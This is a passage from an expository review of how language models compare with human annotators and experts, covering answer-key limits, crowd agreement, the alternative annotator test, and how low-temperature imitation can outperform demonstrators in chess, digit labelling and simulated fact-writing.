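*SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) uses a harder test, in which annotators mark the exact words in a text that express the speaker's emotion. One task has 200 single sentences, and the other has 200 five-sentence passages. Two trained students agreed on the right answers, and three untrained Prolific workers, paid $10 an hour, attempted each item. The F1 score measures how well the chosen words overlap with the students', with a penalty for marking too many or too few phrases.

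In the single-sentence task, the workers averaged 0.458. Ten of the 14 models beat that average when they had to list the phrases, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.673. Sampath and colleagues also computed a "best" human score by taking, for each sentence, whichever of the three workers' answers was closest to the students'. This score was 0.672, practically equal to Qwen3-32B's. On the longer passages, the workers averaged 0.297 and the best-of-three score was 0.506. Ten models again beat the average, but none scored above 0.41.

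The workers highlighted words with a mouse, while the models got their top score on single sentences by listing phrases. When the models had to reproduce the text with the phrases marked, the best one scored only 0.579. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because a model scored zero if it changed any of the original wording, and the workers couldn't change the wording by highlighting it.

The best-of-three score favors the humans because it picks the best answer to each item after scoring. If three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time, but at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent of the questions. They couldn't reach that accuracy in practice, because picking the right answer each time requires the answer key. In general, the average of the best scores on each item is at least as high as the best person's average, and chance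 alone can make it much higher. The models didn't get this advantage, since their scores are averages over five runs, not the best run on each item.

A model that falls short of the best-of-three score is therefore not necessarily worse than any single worker. On the long passages, though, the workers together often found something the models missed. Many of the models' errors on these passages came from marking neutral sentences as emotional.

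### How close a crowd gets to an expert

Hakimi and colleagues compared crowdworkers' majority labels with an expert's. Three or six workers labelled each of 1,200 TikTok comments, and an independent expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the workers' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3 percent of the 120. Agreement was 96.3 percent on the 81 comments where the workers were unanimous and 71.8 percent on the 39 where they split. Split votes can therefore help flag majority labels that an expert might dispute.

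About 84.6 percent of the individual workers' labels matched the expert's, so pooling gained less than four points. If the workers' errors had been independent, even a majority vote of three would have matched the expert about 94 percent of the time. The shortfall could partly be luck, since there were only 120 comments, but it's what you'd expect if the workers found the same comments hard. The expert's labels for borderline comments are also open to dispute.

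Qwen3.5, a 2026 model that anyone can download, agreed with the expert on 75.8 percent of the same comments, a lower rate than either the single workers or their majority vote. In 26 of its 29 disagreements, it labeled a comment hostile when the expert did not. Judging by the expert's notes, it seems to have taken vague remarks to be about immigrants and mistaken criticism of policy for hostility. These six workers had passed a screening test and did far better on average than the MTurk workers with the biomedical abstracts, so crowdworkers vary widely in skill.

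The models' labels were still useful in bulk. Hakimi and colleagues trained some small classifiers on 3,800 comments labelled by one worker each, and others on the same comments labelled by GPT-5.2. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well or slightly better when tested against the crowd's majority labels. GPT-5.2 could label nearly 26,000 comments for $28, less than a tenth of what the 3,800 human labels cost. Training on almost all of those comments produced better classifiers than training on the human labels in three of four cases.

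## Trained coders, specialists and the limits of human answer keys

Most of the studies so far scored annotators against gold labels written by trained coders or a specialist. This works for comparing a model with crowdworkers, who are usually much less accurate than the people who wrote the labels. It stops working once the model is about as accurate as those people, because the model is marked wrong whenever it is right and they are wrong.

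### How a better annotator gets a lower score

Suppose a task has two possible labels and an answer key that is right on 90 percent of items. A model is right on 98 percent, and its errors are independent of the key's. The two agree when both are right (0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882) and when both are wrong (0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002), since each item has only one wrong label. The model therefore scores 88.4 percent, while a perfect annotator would score 90. Judged by the key, the model appears to get 11.6 percent of the items wrong, when it actually gets 2 percent wrong.

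An annotator who makes the same mistakes as the key can outscore a much more accurate model. Suppose an annotator gets 15 percent of items wrong, including the 10 percent that the key gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answers as the key on those. They disagree with the key on only 5 percent of items, so they score 95 percent. That is more than six points above the model, even though they make over seven times as many mistakes. Shared mistakes are likely if the annotator learned the task from the people who wrote the key, or if most readers misunderstand an unclear rule in the same way.

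You can't work out a model's true accuracy from its score either. If a model agrees with this key on 88.4 percent of items and you don't know how its errors overlap with the key's, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 78.4 percent, if it repeats all of the key's mistakes, to 98.4 percent, if it avoids them all. In practice you also don't know the key's accuracy, and you can't infer it from high agreement between the key's makers.

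Scoring against a human-made key therefore can't show that anyone is better than the people who made it, because an exact copy of the key gets the highest possible score and any improvement on it counts as an error.

### Fourteen political science tasks

Researchers can also do without a key and test whether models agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the source of the most recent crowd comparison above, Nakamura, Tan and Yean did this for 14 published political science studies. From each study they took one concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, and drew 100 texts at random. All three, who were doctoral students, independently decided whether each text fitted the concept. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), did the same using the same codebook. The students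 didn't discuss difficult texts or look anything up, because that would have given them information that the models lacked.

On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha with the students between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' average fell to 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44. On these harder tasks, those models agreed with the students at least as much as the students agreed with each other on average.

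Some of the low alphas make agreement look worse than it was. In a study about commercial issues, the students gave the same label 90 percent of the time, but alpha was only 0.37. Few of the texts fitted the concept, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would also have agreed most of the time. On other tasks, agreement was poor. The students agreed on only 53 percent of texts when looking for emotive rhetoric, about what they would have achieved by tossing coins.

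Models and students also struggled with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time and measured how often the models agreed with that student. On the more reliable tasks, the models agreed 89 percent of the time when the other two students agreed, and only 66 percent of the time when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that the texts or the rules were ambiguous, and they tested the idea with a rewritten codebook. The original rules for spotting references to an adversary's domestic politics had produced an alpha of about 0.27 among the students. With clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, it rose to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. The students may have improved partly because they wrote the new rules and had already seen the texts, but most of the recent models improved too, without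 those advantages. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

Hiring specialists would not have produced a dependable answer key for the hard texts. For two of the 14 studies, five political scientists who work on the subjects labelled the same 20 texts as the crowdworkers. On the ten texts per study where the models agreed most, the specialists agreed with one another 93 percent of the time. The models matched them 90 percent of the time and the crowdworkers 68 percent. On the ten texts where the models agreed least, the specialists' agreement with one another fell to 60 percent, and the models matched them 56 percent of the time. The crowdworkers matched them more often, at 66 percent, but with so few texts the difference could easily be chance.

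Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing an answer. If 30 texts out of 100 clearly fit a concept, 60 clearly don't and 10 could go either way, the share that fits is between 30 and 40 percent. Disagreement among models can help find the doubtful texts with little effort, though people still need to check a random sample.

The human coding in this comparison was weaker than it could have been. The students knew political science but had no joint training, no practice round and no chance to reconcile their labels. They also worked from codebooks they had reconstructed from the published articles with GPT-5.5's help. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained coding team would probably have agreed more, and that their study doesn't compare models with trained expert coders. They repeated the exercise with detailed codebooks from three other projects and got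 similar results. In one, a 12-category task on political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels more closely (0.64 and 0.67) than the students did (0.46). But that dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen it in training.

The results suggest that a recent model could replace one of these coders without making the panel much less consistent, which is useful for researchers deciding whether to hire a fourth. They can't show that the model reads the texts more accurately than the panel does, because the students and the models may misread them in the same ways.

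### Rechecking the disputed labels

Researchers can avoid this problem by checking labels against an outside fact when there is one, as Törnberg did with party membership. Most codebook labels cannot be checked this way, but researchers can have experts make a fresh judgment of the items on which a model and the answer key disagree.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues checked published labels from four datasets on factual consistency, in which annotators decide whether a source text supports a generated one. They took 160 items from each dataset and combined the answers of four models, using several prompts for each model. Two of the researchers then judged every item on which the combined answer differed from the published label, without seeing either. They agreed on about 76 percent of these items, and on 93 percent after discussion. In one disputed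 item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The published label for the generated sentence, "She is the nominee in 2016", was "inconsistent".

| Dataset | Items on which the models and the key disagreed | Items on which the experts overturned the key |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
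| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The keys contained many mistakes, but the experts still agreed with them on slightly more than half of the disputed items, so a model that contradicts the key is far from certain to be right. It is more likely to be right when it is confident. When the models' combined answer had a probability above 95 percent, the published label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. Asking new crowd workers would have helped little, because the lightly screened MTurk workers in the same study agreed with one another barely more than by chance (a kappa of 0.07).

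GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73 percent on the published labels to 83 percent on the corrected ones. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from 76 to 73 percent. It also dropped from second to eighth of nine models on a measure of how well a model's confidence separates the two labels. It had probably learned the annotators' mistakes along with the task. A version of DeBERTa-v3 that had first been trained on similar tasks stayed at 87 percent, so training on a dataset's labels doesn't always do this much damage.

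The corrected key is somewhat biased towards the models. The experts rechecked only the items on which the models disagreed with the key, so every correction moved the key towards the models' answer. Where the models and the key were both wrong, the mistake stayed in. GPT-4 was also one of the four models whose answers decided what to recheck. GPT-4o was not, and its accuracy rose by about as much (from 74 to 83 percent), but it may make many of the same mistakes as GPT-4. It would be fairer to recheck a random sample of the undisputed items too. Some of GPT-4's ten-point gain surely reflects real errors in the published labels, but the full ten points is probably a slight overestimate.

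### The alternative annotator test

Rechecking takes experts, and many projects can't afford them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, get around this by scoring both the model and each person against the rest of the human annotators. Their test needs at least three people and usually between 50 and 100 items. For a task with a fixed set of labels, it works like this:

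1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person you set aside.
2. Find the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's. Then find the proportion on which the person's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's proportion, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model beats this person if its proportion is still higher by more than chance would explain.
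4. Repeat this for each person, and correct for the fact that running several tests makes a lucky win more likely.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three people answer "yes", "yes" and "no" to a question about a post, and the model answers "yes". If you compare the model with the third person, the model matches both of the other people and the third person matches neither, so the model wins that item. If you compare the model with either of the first two, each matches one of the two remaining people, so they tie.

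Because of the allowance, a model that passes may be slightly worse than the people it would replace, but good enough for the price. Suppose that a model does at least as well as an expert on 75 percent of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85 percent. The expert is better, but subtracting the allowance of 0.2 lowers the expert's figure to 65 percent, so the model wins if there are enough items.

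Calderon and colleagues tried six models, the best of them from 2024, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, GPT-4o passed on six. Nearly all the models passed at labelling how climate articles framed their subject and at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on experts' comparisons of pairs of chatbot conversations or experts' ratings of summaries, although two passed on the summaries after seeing four worked examples. Results also differed within the dataset of skin lesion images, where models passed at judging colour but had difficulty with asymmetry and irregular borders. Across all the ways of prompting, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

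The test has no fixed answer key and scores the humans too, so a model can beat them, but this only partly removes the limit set by human judgment. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on tasks with fixed labels, an annotator who always gives the majority label gets the best possible result. If most of the panel misreads a text and the model reads it correctly, the model loses that item. The test can therefore show that a model represents the group's view better than most of its members do, but not that the model is better than the pooled crowd.

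A researcher could also get a model to pass the test by choosing weak annotators. Disagreement among annotators usually makes the test harder to pass because it adds noise, but Calderon and colleagues found in simulations that a model can still pass. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and to use an allowance below 0.1 when agreement is low.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item and replaces one of them with the model's. The model passes if agreement among the labels is no worse after the replacement. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

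### Where specialists keep a lead

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, collected 20 datasets of human judgments, called JUDGE-BENCH, and had 11 models make the same judgments. These ranged from the grammar of sentences to the quality of translations and summaries. GPT-4o, which did best on ratings, had an average correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings and an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks with fixed categories. Safety and toxicity tasks had some of the lowest scores, partly because models often refused to answer and the researchers replaced the refusals with random answers.

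On ratings, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that models and non-experts may both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria, though they call this speculative. If they're right, an answer key made by crowd workers would inflate models' scores for the same reason that the 95 percent annotator did so well. They also note that people and models may appear to agree simply because they have similar biases.

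Where several people had judged the same items, the study also measured how well one person agreed with the group's combined judgment. Most models scored lower than a single person. On ratings of conversations from the Switchboard collection, GPT-4o reached 0.66 and a single person 0.80. Exceptions included generated recipes, where GPT-4o reached 0.78 and a single person 0.65. The comparison seems to favour the humans slightly, because each person's judgments apparently count towards the combined one, and there were typically only three people.

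Specialists' lead is easier to examine in translation, where annotators follow detailed professional rules. Their skill also matters when people judge whether a machine's translation beats a human's. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) tested four models under two sets of rules in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator marks each error's type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score, counting a major error five times as much as a minor one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator marks errors as major or minor but chooses the overall score directly.

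The ESA data covered 44 combinations of language pair and kind of text, such as news or literature. People agreed with each other significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them in 20 of these combinations, and significantly less in eight. The other three models did worse against the human standard. The models were particularly weak at marking minor errors. On one MQM dataset, two people's marks for these errors matched with an F1 of 0.33, while a person's and a model's matched with an F1 of only 0.12 to 0.17. This weakness matters more as translation systems improve, because minor errors then account for most of the difference between systems.

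The models failed most clearly at scoring translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60 percent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and under the instructions, anything in the wrong language or variety should get zero. The human annotators followed this rule, and their alpha was above 0.90. The models, given the same instructions, gave high scores to these otherwise accurate translations, so their agreement with the annotators was worse than chance.

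Elsewhere, the human annotations were often unreliable. Apart from Egyptian Arabic, nearly all the alphas, whether between two people or between a person and a model, were below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues also had two rounds of professional MQM annotation for 70 language pairs. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the two rounds agreed about as well as chance or worse, yet Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. This suggests that one of the human rounds was faulty, and researchers with only that round would probably have attributed the low agreement to the model.

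Specialists may also know things that their codebook leaves out. In a project on tutoring transcripts, two experts met weekly for six months to label sessions, settle disagreements and refine their rules. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a faster way. They gave the experts' earliest codebook to six models, which labelled 6,595 utterances the experts had never seen. Experts then labelled some of those the models disagreed on most and explained their reasoning, and a model used these explanations to revise the codebook.

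With the revised codebook, the models' combined labels matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for the codebook that had taken six months. When experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules instead, the best result was 60.5 percent. The expert input took only a few hours but seems to have been essential, since two automatic methods for improving the instructions without gold labels did worse than the unrevised codebook.

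Even with the best codebook, the models disagreed with the experts on about 35 percent of the utterances. It is hard to tell how many of these disagreements were model errors, because the experts had settled their labels in discussions that no codebook fully records. The seven-point gain is also hard to interpret, because the people who wrote the explanations already knew the project. The models may partly have learned to label as these experts do, which would raise their score even where the experts were wrong.

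## How averaging out errors lets an imitator outperform its demonstrators

Most of the comparisons so far set a model against people who hadn't taught it, so they don't show whether a model can beat its own demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simple assumptions, a model that reproduces its demonstrators exactly can never beat them, but that a small change in how it picks its answers sometimes lets it do so. They tested the idea on chess.

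### Exact imitation earns the average score

The theory has k demonstrators, f₁ to f_k. Given an input x, such as a chess position or a question, demonstrator fᵢ produces output y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Using probabilities allows for people who would answer differently on different days. To produce a training example, draw an input, choose one of the demonstrators at random with equal chances, and record that person's answer. The training data then follow the mixture of all the demonstrators:

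f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

A reward r(x, y) gives points for each output, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R(f) is the average reward, as before. The model never sees the rewards, only the recorded answers. Zhang and colleagues give it unlimited examples and let it represent any function at all, so it ends up with f̄ exactly. Transcendence means that R(model) is greater than the largest R(fᵢ). An exact imitator can't achieve this:

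1. On a given input, the model's expected reward is the sum of f̄(y|x) · r(x, y) over all outputs y.
2. Because f̄ is the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, this sum is the average of their expected rewards on that input.
3. Averaging over all the inputs in the test gives R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k.
4. An average is never larger than its largest member, so at least one demonstrator does at least as well as the model.

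More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, since the theory already assumes unlimited amounts of both. Step 2 is the weak point because it requires every demonstrator to be equally likely to answer every input. If people mostly write about what they know, good answers are overrepresented in the data and the proof no longer applies.

### Lowering the temperature

The proof covers a model that samples its answers straight from the mixture, but a model that has learned the mixture doesn't have to do that. At sampling temperature τ, you raise each probability to the power 1/τ, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

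p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ), summed over all outputs y′

Take a question with five options, where the mixture gives the right one a probability of 0.6 and each of the four wrong ones 0.1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes and the model is right 60 percent of the time. At 0.5, you square the probabilities, which gives 0.36 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. The total is 0.40, so the right answer now has a probability of 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. At 0.25 it has 0.997, and as the temperature approaches zero it approaches 1. (The formula in Zhang and colleagues' proofs applies the temperature slightly differently. It gives other values at intermediate temperatures but the same limit near zero, and the proofs use only the limit.)

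At a temperature near zero, the model always gives the most probable answer in the mixture. If each demonstrator has one fixed answer to each question, this is the answer most common among them, so the model in effect follows their vote. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner at chess who always plays the move that an audience of weak players shouts loudest. Most of those players will blunder at some point in the game, but usually not all on the same move.

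Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most probable answer would beat that demonstrator. A low temperature therefore doesn't guarantee transcendence.

The vote can come from a single person. Suppose one demonstrator knows every answer but picks at random from the five options half the time. This person is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and gives each wrong answer with probability 0.1, which is the distribution in the example. A model that learned from this person alone would get every question right at a low enough temperature. In effect, it takes a vote among the answers this person would give on different occasions.

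Combining people's answers can also correct habitual errors, which asking one person repeatedly can't. In a case similar to one that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, two demonstrators each give the right answer 45 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer, different for each person, 55 percent of the time. A model trained on either person alone would always be wrong at a low temperature. If it is trained on both equally, it gives the right answer a probability of 45 percent and each wrong answer 27.5 percent, so at a low temperature it is always right.

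Zhang and colleagues prove the same for demonstrators who each know one subject and guess at random on the rest. With five such people, five equally common subjects and five options per question, every demonstrator scores 36 percent. When their answers are pooled, the right option on any question has a probability of 0.36 and each wrong one has 0.16, because the random guesses are spread evenly. A model trained on these answers would therefore score 100 percent at a low temperature, even with no information about who knew which subject.

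### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

In all these examples, the wrong answers are spread out. Now suppose that most of the demonstrators share a false belief, so that one wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, the right answer has 0.25 and the other three have 0.05 each.

| Temperature | Chance of the right answer if errors are scattered | Chance of the right answer if most people share an error |
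|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 2.9% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give the most common answer more often, whether or not it is right. When most demonstrators make the same error, the model gives the minority's correct answer less often.

A real test would contain both kinds of question. If four fifths of the questions are like the first column and one fifth like the second, the model scores 53 percent at a temperature of 1 and 80 percent near zero. The lower temperature puts it 27 points above the average demonstrator, but someone who scores 85 percent would still beat it. In the majority-vote arithmetic above, the human crowds with shared difficulties levelled off in the same way.

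### Chess models that outplay their teachers

To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games played from January to October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its records. They made separate training sets from games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, where 1500 is about average. They then trained a network, called a ChessFormer, on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each network had 50 million parameters, which is very small by the standards of chatbots. The training data included moves and results but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

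Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine that can play at reduced strength. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Zhang and colleagues had rated the Stockfish levels on Lichess by playing them against bots that imitate human players, and the weakest level had a rating of about 1550.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues also give a figure nearer 1450 for the first. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. On this kind of rating scale, a player rated 450 points higher than an opponent should score about 93 percent of the points in their games, so the first model should comfortably beat almost anyone whose games it learned from. The model with a cap of 1500 played only about as well as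 the best players in its data.

The models never played these people, so the ratings depend on the assumption that results against engines carry over to games against humans. Still, a 450-point gain is far too big to be measurement noise.

To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 100 games that the 1000-cap model played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. In each position, they sampled 100 moves from the same model at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish evaluate them all.

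| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in its top three | Move is in its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model improves mainly by doing much better in a few important positions, which is what you'd expect if it is avoiding blunders. For instance, if the model had a one in ten chance of playing a move that lowers its chance of winning by 50 points, never playing that move would gain it 5 points on average. The model moved about 38 times per game, so modest gains per move can add up to a big difference in results.

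It was still an ordinary player. Seven in ten of its moves differed from Stockfish's first choice, and even Stockfish's weakest level was still favoured to beat it.

The theory also assumes that every demonstrator could be asked about every input, but in a real chess game nearly every position after about move 15 is new, so there are no earlier moves from that position to average. The model has to infer from similar positions what players would do. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations grouped positions partly by who was winning. This suggests that the model recognises relevant similarities, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to average out mistakes.

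### Why the third chess model didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They say, roughly, that you can think of a 1000-rated player as a noisy 1500-rated player, but not of a 1500-rated player as a noisy 2000-rated one. The 1000-rated players know roughly what a 1500-rated player knows but often make mistakes, and different players make different ones. A 2000-rated player probably understands things that hardly any 1500-rated player does, so a vote among 1500-rated players can't supply that understanding.

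They tested this by measuring how much people's moves varied in the same position. They used entropy, which is zero if everyone plays the same move and highest if all legal moves are equally common, and divided it by its maximum for the number of legal moves. On average, this normalized entropy was highest in the 1000-cap data and lowest in the 1500-cap data, as it should be if the explanation is correct.

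This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game, where many of the important mistakes happen. Better players also make fewer mistakes and therefore agree more often, so entropy would fall with rating under almost any explanation. All three models ended up with a rating of about 1500, which could be close to the limit for a small network that isn't given the board position, whoever it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help decide between these explanations.

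Maia, an older family of chess programs, gives another reason for doubt. It consists of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in a narrow band of ratings. The lowest, trained on players rated 1100 to 1200, consistently plays at about 1500, and Zhang and colleagues say this inspired their work. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, every Maia plays above the band it learned from, because playing one is like playing a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. The nine include networks trained on players rated around 1500 and 1900. If those also gain from averaging, players at those levels still make plenty of scattered mistakes, and the third ChessFormer's failure must have some other cause. It may matter that its training data included everyone below 1500, so weaker players also influenced its predictions.

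Lichess adds that Maia still makes many human-like blunders. These are presumably the ones most players in its rating band would make, which averaging doesn't remove.

Zhang and colleagues caution that denoising offers no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond what a human expert could devise, and that they have not shown any new abstract reasoning. This fits the theory, in which a model at a low temperature gives an answer that its demonstrators already favoured, so it can't produce one that none of them would have given. But the model can still play a whole game better than any of them would. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each demonstrator gets each step right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. A demonstrator finishes without a mistake only 36 percent of the time, while a model that picks their most common answer at each step almost always does.

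### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Image classification offers a simpler version of the problem of new chess positions, because a network can learn from labels that contain people's mistakes even when it sees only one label for each picture. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. Before training, some labels were changed at random to one of the other nine digits. Each image kept the same label throughout training, so the network couldn't average away an error by seeing the image again.

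A small network trained on correctly labeled digits misclassified 1.01 percent of new ones. Its error rate rose to only 2.29 percent when half of the training labels were wrong, and to 8.23 percent when 80 percent were wrong, so the network was far more accurate than the labels it had learned from.

This works for the same reason as the five-option example. If 80 percent of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, then among images of a 7, 20 percent carry the label 7 and about 9 percent carry each of the others. The right label is still more than twice as common as any other. The network treats similar images alike, so it effectively pools the labels of all the images that look like a 7. A classifier then reports its most probable label, which amounts to sampling at a temperature of zero. The method must fail completely when 90 percent of the labels are wrong, because all ten labels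 are then equally common. Guan and colleagues found that the error rate rose sharply when labels became extremely unreliable.

It also takes many bad labels to match one good label. Guan and colleagues estimated how many using mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. A correct label carries 2.3 units, and one that is right 20 percent of the time carries only 0.044, so it takes about 52 of the bad labels to replace a good one. By this calculation, 60,000 bad labels should be worth 1,148 good ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 good labels gave similar results. For labels that are right half the time, the same formula gives between four and five labels for each good one.

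Averaging removes errors only if they are random, as Guan and colleagues stress. If the labellers had all read a certain style of 7 as a 1, the network would have learned to do the same.

Guan and colleagues trained networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that specialists diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye and grade on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4 percent of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade only 70.7 percent of the time. The networks learned from more than 126,000 images that 54 doctors had graded between them, and were tested on images for which three retina specialists had agreed on a grade. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong 23.83 percent of the time. Training a network to predict each doctor's grades separately and averaging the predictions reduced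 this to 21.86 percent, and learning how much weight to give each doctor's predicted grades reduced it to 20.58 percent.

Guan and colleagues didn't report how often individual doctors were wrong on the same test. But two doctors who agree 55.4 percent of the time must be wrong at least 22.3 percent of the time on average, by the arithmetic used for the MTurk workers. That is slightly more than the best network's error rate, which suggests that the network beat the average doctor whose labels it was trained on. The gap is small, though, and the agreement figure may come from different images.

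### An equation that beats the judge it copies

Psychologists reported a version of this effect long before neural networks worked well. They asked people, often professionals, to make many judgments from a list of facts, then fitted a simple equation to predict each person's judgments from the same facts. Although the equation was fitted only to that person's judgments, it was often more accurate than the person. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains that such an equation corrects for people's inconsistent use of the facts.

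The standard formula for this research also shows when copying a judge backfires. A judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgments and outcomes, is

r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₛ²) · √(1 − Rₑ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best equation could predict the outcomes from the facts, Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows their own rule, and G is how closely that rule matches the best equation. C is the correlation between the judge's departures from the rule and the part of the outcomes that the best equation misses. The accuracy of the equation that copies the judge is G · Rₑ.

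Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.7 and Rₛ is 0.8. If C is zero, the judge's departures from the equation are pure noise, and the judge's accuracy is 0.50 while the equation's is 0.63. If C is 0.3, because the judge sometimes notices something important that the equation leaves out, the judge also reaches 0.63 and the equation has no advantage. The judge's departures may therefore include real insight as well as noise, and smoothing removes both.

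Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 such studies and found that the equations were more successful than the judges overall. They found no clear evidence that it mattered whether the judges were experts or novices. Results varied a lot between tasks. For nine physicians who estimated the probability of coronary artery disease, the equations' correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher than the physicians'. For ten clinical experts who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, it was at least 0.14 lower than the experts'.

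### A hundred unreliable writers

Chess moves and eye grades are unlike ordinary prose, so Abreu and colleagues tested denoising on written facts. They used a network of roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things, so that the language model, GPT-2, couldn't have been trained on them already. Each simulated expert knew the same share of the facts and believed something false but plausible in place of each of the rest, with one entity replaced by another of the same type, such as one country by another. The experts then wrote short paragraphs of simple sentences stating their beliefs.

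Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 10 million of these paragraphs, then asked it to complete sentences about the true facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of the queries correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts', as expected if exact imitation earns only their average score.

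For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the truth and the other 80 are scattered over many false alternatives, so the truth is usually the most common answer. The number of experts matters because each expert repeats their own false beliefs in every paragraph. With only one expert, the model would see each false belief as often as each true one, and lowering the temperature would not separate them. One person's slips can average out within their own work, but averaging out settled false beliefs requires people who believe different things.

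It is harder to say how much denoising contributes to the success of actual language models. Zhang and colleagues ran several, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the models' scores. This is consistent with denoising but doesn't show transcendence, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have done.

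ChatGPT's results in the MTurk experiment suggest that the temperature setting explains little of its lead over the crowdworkers. At a temperature of 1, two runs of a perfect imitator of those workers would agree only about as often as two workers did, which was 56 percent of the time, while two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91 percent of the time. ChatGPT's answers were already concentrated on one label for most texts, so a lower temperature had little variation left to reduce. That concentration may come from the way the model uses a codebook or from its training after the imitation stage.

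The simulated experts also had an advantage over real writers, because Abreu and colleagues drew each expert's errors independently. Real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, so a model that learned from real people would need some way to give more weight to those who do know it.

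## How drawing on the right source, and combining sources, adds skill

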